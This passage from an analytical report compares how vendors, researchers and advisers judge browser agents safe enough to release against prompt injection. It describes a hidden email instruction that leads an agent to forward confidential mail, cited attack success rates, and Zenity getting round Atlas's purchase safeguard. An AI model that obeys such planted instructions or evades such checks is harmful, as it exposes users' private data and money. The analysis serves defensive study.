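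Anthropic fixed that case by checking the account as well as the address, and now describes an approved address as a "capability grant". Approving a site on the browser lists also grants capabilities. A company that approves its mail service gives the agent a way to email anyone, and one that approves a document service may give it a way to share files with strangers.

### When a classifier approves instead of the user

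Unlike the designs above, the August 2026 release of Claude in Chrome reduced the role of user approval. The action classifier now approves actions that users once approved themselves, although users can switch this off.

For routine clicks, replacing human approval with an automated check mostly makes the safeguard stronger. In the coding study, auto mode stopped far more dangerous commands than the human testers did, and the testers would have caught few of the commands that auto mode missed. Experienced Claude Code users auto-approve actions about twice as often as new users, though they also interrupt the agent more.

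The study is less informative about sending email, because a coding command can be hard to interpret, whereas most people would notice a message about to go to an unfamiliar address. User approval also guards against forged clicks from other extensions. The change therefore removes a useful layer for messages and shared documents. Restoring approval for those actions alone would produce far fewer prompts than asking about every click, and users might read them more carefully. Duet already takes roughly this approach.

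### Which designs stop the forwarded email

In the earlier example, a user asked the agent to draft replies to meeting requests and received an email with hidden instructions to forward confidential mail. The instructions might fool the model, and the action classifier might then miss the attempt to forward the mail.

| Design | What happens to the confidential mail | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|
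| SOPGuard | It goes out, because the agent never leaves the mail site | Unattended copying between sites |
| SPIDES, with message text labelled untrusted | The agent can't send it unless the user approves | Unattended clicks in the mailbox once the agent has read a message itself |
| Cowork browser without the mail login | The agent can't reach it | All work in the mailbox |
| Cowork browser with the mail login | It goes out | Little |
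| Claude Duet | The user has to approve it, if Duet recognises the message as sensitive | Sending sensitive messages unattended |
| Hidden password filling | It goes out | Unattended sign-in |
| Approved site list that includes the mailbox | It goes out | Work on other sites |

Only two of the designs in the table protect the mail without depending on a classifier, and one of them makes the task impossible. With the other, SPIDES, the agent could still write the drafts. It would pass each message to the second model and put the hidden reply into a draft, so the main model would never see the order to forward anything. The second model would see the order, and might copy private text into the reply if it had received other messages at the same time. SPIDES would allow that text into the draft because the text stays on the mail site, but the user could notice it before sending.

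Many meeting requests need a decision, such as whether a proposed time is free. If the agent reveals a message to itself to make that decision, SPIDES requires the user to approve every later click in the mailbox. Someone with 30 requests could face dozens of prompts and might be approving them without looking by the end.

A simpler limit would suit this task better: the agent could be allowed to write drafts but not send them. That is hard to enforce in a browser, where the agent sends an email with the same click command it uses for other actions. As Zverev and colleagues point out, that command may follow a link or delete an account, depending on the page. A connector to the mail service could have separate commands for drafting and sending, and give the agent only the first. The agent could then do everything the user had asked, and the worst result of the hidden text through the mailbox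 would be a bad draft. But people also want to use browser agents on internal dashboards, old systems and supplier portals that have no connector, where the agent has only the general-purpose click.

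## Who judges these products ready, and by what standard

Anthropic sells Claude in Chrome even though nothing in its default mode is certain to stop the forwarded email, so the company has decided that the remaining risk is acceptable. Several researchers, analysts and officials have either concluded that the risk from products of this kind is unacceptable or set conditions that the products don't meet. Some of these judgements are older than the current safeguards, but most of the disagreement is about what counts as safe enough.

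### Anthropic's three releases

When Anthropic announced its pilot in August 2025, it called browser agents inevitable because so much work happens in browsers, and noted that other companies were already releasing them. It also said it needed real users, since internal tests can't reproduce the requests people make or the sites they visit. Anthropic sought testers whose set-ups weren't safety-critical or otherwise sensitive, and advised them to avoid financial, legal and medical sites. Before a wider release, it wanted to learn how to get attack success rates "much closer to zero".

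| Date | Who had access | Attack success rate cited, safeguards on | Condition for going further |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 1,000 subscribers to Max, a higher-priced plan | 11.2% | Rates "much closer to zero" |
| November 2025 | All Max subscribers | 1.4%, on a different test | None stated |
| August 2026 | Every paid plan, with automatic approval of actions | 0% to 0.3%, on a harder test | None stated |

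The condition from August 2025 included no number or test, so nobody can check whether Anthropic met it. In November, Anthropic wrote that its improvements had "informed our decision" to expand access. Its main evidence was a chart showing that the new version had improved on the one from the pilot's launch. In the same post, Anthropic acknowledged that a 1% attack success rate was a meaningful risk.

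By August 2026, the defences gave Anthropic "the confidence" to make the extension generally available. The company deserves some credit for adding a harder test when its newest models already had attack success rates of zero on the old one. It reported a 0.3% rate for Fable 5 on the harder test and wrote that it was still working on the attacks behind that figure, so it evidently did not require a rate of zero for release.

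But nobody outside Anthropic knows what rate it required. If Fable 5 had scored 1%, the company might have delayed the release, restricted that model, or gone ahead. A pass mark published beforehand would have settled this. For example, it could have set a maximum number of scenarios that skilled attackers could break in the complete product, with a stricter maximum for severe harm. Anthropic would have needed to update the pass mark as attacks improved, but could have done so before each round of testing.

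The August release also exposed far more people to attack. If each of the extension's 3 million listed users faced one attack as strong as those in the tests, a 0.3% success rate would mean 9,000 hijacks, compared with 112 for the pilot's 1,000 users at 11.2%. This is only a rough illustration, because the two rates come from different tests and most listed users may not be active. Total hijacks and the reward for finding a working attack can both rise even when each user is much safer.

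Anthropic also hasn't published the results the pilot was meant to produce. Its August announcement lists monitoring of real use as one source of the attacks used in training, but gives no figures for how many injections users encountered or how many led to hijacks. It doesn't discuss outsiders' findings either, though Zenity had reported its attacks on Claude by January and *Yet another research breaks the hype bubble for AI browsers* (Priyadarshini, 2026) had covered the University of Washington study on 3 July.

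### OpenAI's concession

In December 2025, two months after launching Atlas, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", much like scams aimed at people. It offered the product anyway because it expected to find many attacks before criminals did. It can study its own models from the inside, knows its defences, and has more computing power than most attackers. It can also train the next version of the agent on each attack it finds, which should make attacks harder to carry out over time.

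This argument supports lowering the risk but does not set an acceptable level. OpenAI eventually wants users to be able to trust its agent as they would a "highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend", but it did not claim that Atlas had met this standard.

The concession is good evidence that prompt injection has no complete fix in sight, because OpenAI had a commercial reason not to make it. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, reported that outside experts called the risks "a feature not a bug". Anthropic's 0% result for Opus 5, which The Decoder later contrasted with the concession, doesn't contradict it because the result covers only one set of attacks.

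OpenAI has since added two other justifications. The first is that users should decide for themselves. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (February 2026) announced "Elevated Risk" labels for some features, with explanations of what could go wrong. OpenAI will remove a label once it decides that security advances have "sufficiently mitigated those risks for general use". This implies that customers can already use features whose risks OpenAI does not yet consider sufficiently mitigated.

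The same announcement introduced Lockdown Mode, OpenAI's strictest protection, for its most exposed customers, such as executives and security teams. The setting turns off agent mode. It also limits browsing to stored copies of pages, so that no live request can carry data to an attacker. OpenAI considers Lockdown Mode unnecessary for most users but began offering it on personal accounts in June.

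The second justification is containment. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie and some lies to work, so a separate system limits how much the worker can give away. OpenAI wrote that scanners placed between an agent and the web usually miss well-developed attacks, because recognising them is as hard as recognising a lie. In one reported attack on ChatGPT, an email disguised as a follow-up to a staff restructuring worked half the time.

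OpenAI's main example of a limit is Safe Url, which tries to detect when the agent is about to send a third party information it learned in the conversation. It then either blocks the transfer or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation. OpenAI's stated goal is that dangerous actions and transfers of sensitive information should not happen "silently or without appropriate safeguards". Under this standard, an agent can be fooled as long as something outside the model catches the consequence.

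OpenAI still tells users that its protections against hidden instructions reduce the risk without removing it, but its agents can now do more. Its dots, introduced in September 2026, are agents that keep working between conversations. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), each dot has its own computer, and users can write rules for what it may do. OpenAI also says that a separate check runs before a dot acts. Since 2 December, dots have been able to sign in to websites with saved logins. According to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), the user approves the sign-in, and the dot then stays signed in until the session expires.

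### Google's aim

Parker said in December 2025 that Google's aim for Chrome is to make it "difficult and costly for attackers to cause harm". This aim also gives a direction for improvement without specifying how safe the product must be. Google uses attack success rates internally to check that a software change hasn't made the agent easier to hijack. In its automated tests, it prioritizes attacks that could reach many people through advertisements or social media posts, and those that could do lasting harm, such as by making payments or stealing credentials. It offers outsiders up to $20,000 for demonstrating a breach of the agent's security boundaries.

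Google is less guarded with businesses. In a post about Chrome's enterprise version, it called the browser "one of the easiest and safest places" for employees and agents to work together. One reason it gave is that a signed-in employee's browser already follows the employer's access rules. Those rules control which sites and documents an employee can open, but they don't separate the employer's text from a stranger's on an approved site. The claim is part of a sales pitch and adds little to Parker's more careful account.

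### Researchers who consider the products unready

"Browser agents aren't ready for the public," David Kohlbrenner said in the University of Washington's announcement of the same-origin study. Kohlbrenner was warning about agents in browsers that hold the user's credentials, and acknowledged that the products "may get there in time". Franziska Roesner, the other senior researcher, said companies were releasing them under competitive pressure. Perplexity had not replied when the paper appeared and has since declined the researchers' report.

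The judgement rests on tests from January and February 2026, before Anthropic published any results for auto mode. Those results might change estimates of how often attacks work, but not the researchers' main objection, which is that agents now rely on learned resistance to attacks instead of a fixed boundary between sites. The objection also applies more to some products than to others. Live Science's *AI web browsers 'aren't ready for the public,' scientists warn* reports that the researchers were particularly cautious about Claude, Atlas and Comet, and considered Brave, Edge and Firefox more secure because their agents could do less.

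Vardanyan (2025), who builds these agents, takes a stricter view. *Building Browser Agents* argues that "even minimal failure rates remain unacceptable" for agents with access to email, banking and company systems, but elsewhere it gives 1% as the unacceptable rate. These are different standards, since Anthropic's current rates are below 1% but no learned defence can guarantee zero. The paper draws on published attacks, including Brave's on Comet, and on a year of running a commercial browser agent. Vardanyan recommends specialised agents whose limits are written in code. Vardanyan founded FillApp, which has its own browser agent, and so has an interest in that recommendation, though not in the claim that browser agents are dangerous.

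Vardanyan and Anthropic both wrote about a 1% attack success rate in November 2025. Anthropic called it a meaningful risk and expanded access, while Vardanyan called it unacceptable for powerful accounts. Their disagreement was hardly about the facts, so a more precise measurement would not have resolved it.

### Advice from Gartner and the NCSC

In December 2025 the technology advisory firm Gartner told security chiefs that they "must block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future", according to Thurrott's *Gartner*. Its report, *Cybersecurity Must Block AI Browsers for Now*, gave prompt injection as one reason. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* lists others that safer handling of injections would not fix, including agents that book the wrong flights, company data sent to an outside AI service, and employees who have an agent complete their security training.

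Gartner advised companies to block the products until they could manage the risks adequately, and thought that those with little tolerance for risk might have to block them for longer. It didn't say how low the attack rate would have to be for companies to stop blocking them, and it doesn't appear to have revised the advice since the 2026 results. Its clients shape its view. A security chief takes the blame for a breach but gets little credit for the hours an agent saves, so blocking is the safer recommendation for both the client and Gartner.

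Javvad Malik of KnowBe4, a security training company, objected to blanket bans, saying that they rarely last and that companies should assess each AI service separately. If an employer bans an agent that employees find useful, they may use it unsupervised on their own computers. If the employer instead allows the agent only on approved sites and blocks its access to mailboxes, the security team can at least see it being used.

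The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises on computer security, has focused on how developers should build these systems. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C compared prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Developers can stop SQL injection completely by sending the database its command and the user's text separately, so the database never runs the text as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next piece of text from everything it has received, whoever wrote it.

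David C, a technical director at the NCSC, concluded in December 2025 that developers can lower the likelihood and impact of prompt injection attacks but may never eliminate them. A system that can't tolerate the remaining risk "may not be a good use case for LLMs" (large language models). David C advised developers to plan for the worst an attacker could do with the agent's tools, limit those tools with fixed rules, and watch for failed attacks, because attackers usually need several tries. David C also warned buyers about products whose makers claim to stop prompt injection altogether.

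Anthropic's later results are evidence that developers can make attacks much less likely, as David C expected, and the post's description of how models process text still holds. David C writes about AI systems in general and neither approves nor rejects browser agents. Whether a browser agent is safe enough to release depends on what it can reach and how much loss its owner can bear.

### Five standards

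Vendors and critics are using at least five standards, often without naming them.

Willison's standard in 2025 was **no successful attacks**, and Vardanyan applies the same standard to powerful accounts. The standard is clear, and a product fails it after one successful attack. But no test can show that a product meets it, because the next attack might work. In practice, the standard rules out giving agents certain powers.

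The easiest standard to test is whether a product is **better than the last version**, and this standard supported Anthropic's November release. OpenAI also promised to make Atlas more secure "with every iteration". But a vendor can keep meeting this standard with a dangerous product if the earlier versions were worse, and the 2025 pilot would have met it.

**No worse than a person** is close to OpenAI's comparison with a careful colleague. How demanding this standard is depends on the attack. People fall for phishing, so an agent might already match them on ordinary fraudulent emails. But Roesner pointed out that after 30 years of work on browser security, a person can visit almost any website safely. An agent is worse than a person at this if a hidden sentence can turn it against its user, even rarely. Kohlbrenner similarly said that agents still fall for attacks that would not fool a human.

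The NCSC's approach, and much of OpenAI's since March 2026, is to keep **harm within a limit**. Outsiders can check this more easily than a success rate, at least where the limits are fixed rules. But someone has to choose the limit, and one low enough to be safe may leave no reason to use the agent.

OpenAI's labels rely on informed consent, which users can't give without knowing roughly how often attacks succeed and what they could lose. Anthropic publishes part of that information. OpenAI's labels explain the type of risk, but by June 2026 the company's safety documents had given no attack success rate for browsing. Willison's doubt that ordinary users can judge these risks applies even when the figures are available.

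### The standards applied to three tasks

The table gives the answer each standard suggests for a current agent with several learned safeguards. In the first column, the agent works in a separate browser without the user's logins.

| Standard | Reading public pages | Moving money | Handling work email |
|---|---|---|---|
| No successful attack | Acceptable only if false answers don't count | No | No |
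| Better than the last version | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No worse than a person | Probably, for pages the user would check anyway | Not shown | Not shown |
| Harm within a limit | Yes | Yes, with a low spending limit | Drafts only, unless the user approves each message |
| Informed consent | Yes | Yes, for the user's own money | Only if the employer agrees too |

Four of the five standards would allow an agent to read public pages, and the fifth would too if it did not count a false answer as a successful attack. The worst likely results are a wrong answer or a leak of something the user typed into the request. The BrowseSafe++ results suggest that wrong answers may be fairly common when the attacker is determined. They matter less to a user choosing a holiday than to one checking a medicine's dose.

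Even a task that only involves reading is no longer low-risk when the agent works in someone's everyday browser with their logins. Zenity's WhatsApp attack on Atlas began with a comment on a public post. The risk depends more on what the agent can access than on what the user has asked it to do.

Vendors already limit what agents can do alone when making payments. According to Anthropic, Claude asked the user before making a purchase in the 2025 pilot. Google's agent tries to get permission for a payment or hand the final step to the user. OpenAI barred Atlas from clicking the purchase button, though Zenity found a way around that rule. A limit set by the bank or card company would have applied however the agent made the purchase, like the refund limit in OpenAI's example.

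Such a limit also makes a small attack success rate easier to accept. The user in the earlier example, who meets ten injections a year at a 0.3% success rate, has about a 3% chance of a hijack. If one hijack could take $20,000, the expected loss is up to $600 a year. With a card limited to $50, it is at most $1.50, which many people would reasonably accept for the convenience even though the attack success rate is the same.

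Nobody can put a similar limit on the harm from a leaked email, because even if a company caps how many messages an agent sends in a day, a single confidential attachment may do all the damage. The NCSC post recommends a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing text from some party should have only that party's privileges. A stranger who emails an employee can't read the rest of the mailbox or send messages in the employee's name, so an agent couldn't do either while reading the stranger's email. This would rule out most of what people want an email agent to do.

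Consent is also harder to obtain for email than for payments. Someone who lets an agent use a personal card is mostly risking their own money, but a work mailbox contains messages from colleagues, customers and job applicants who never agreed to the risk. An employee who clicks through a warning can't agree for them. The employer can accept the risk for the company, which is the decision Gartner was advising on, but it may also have a duty to keep these people's information private.
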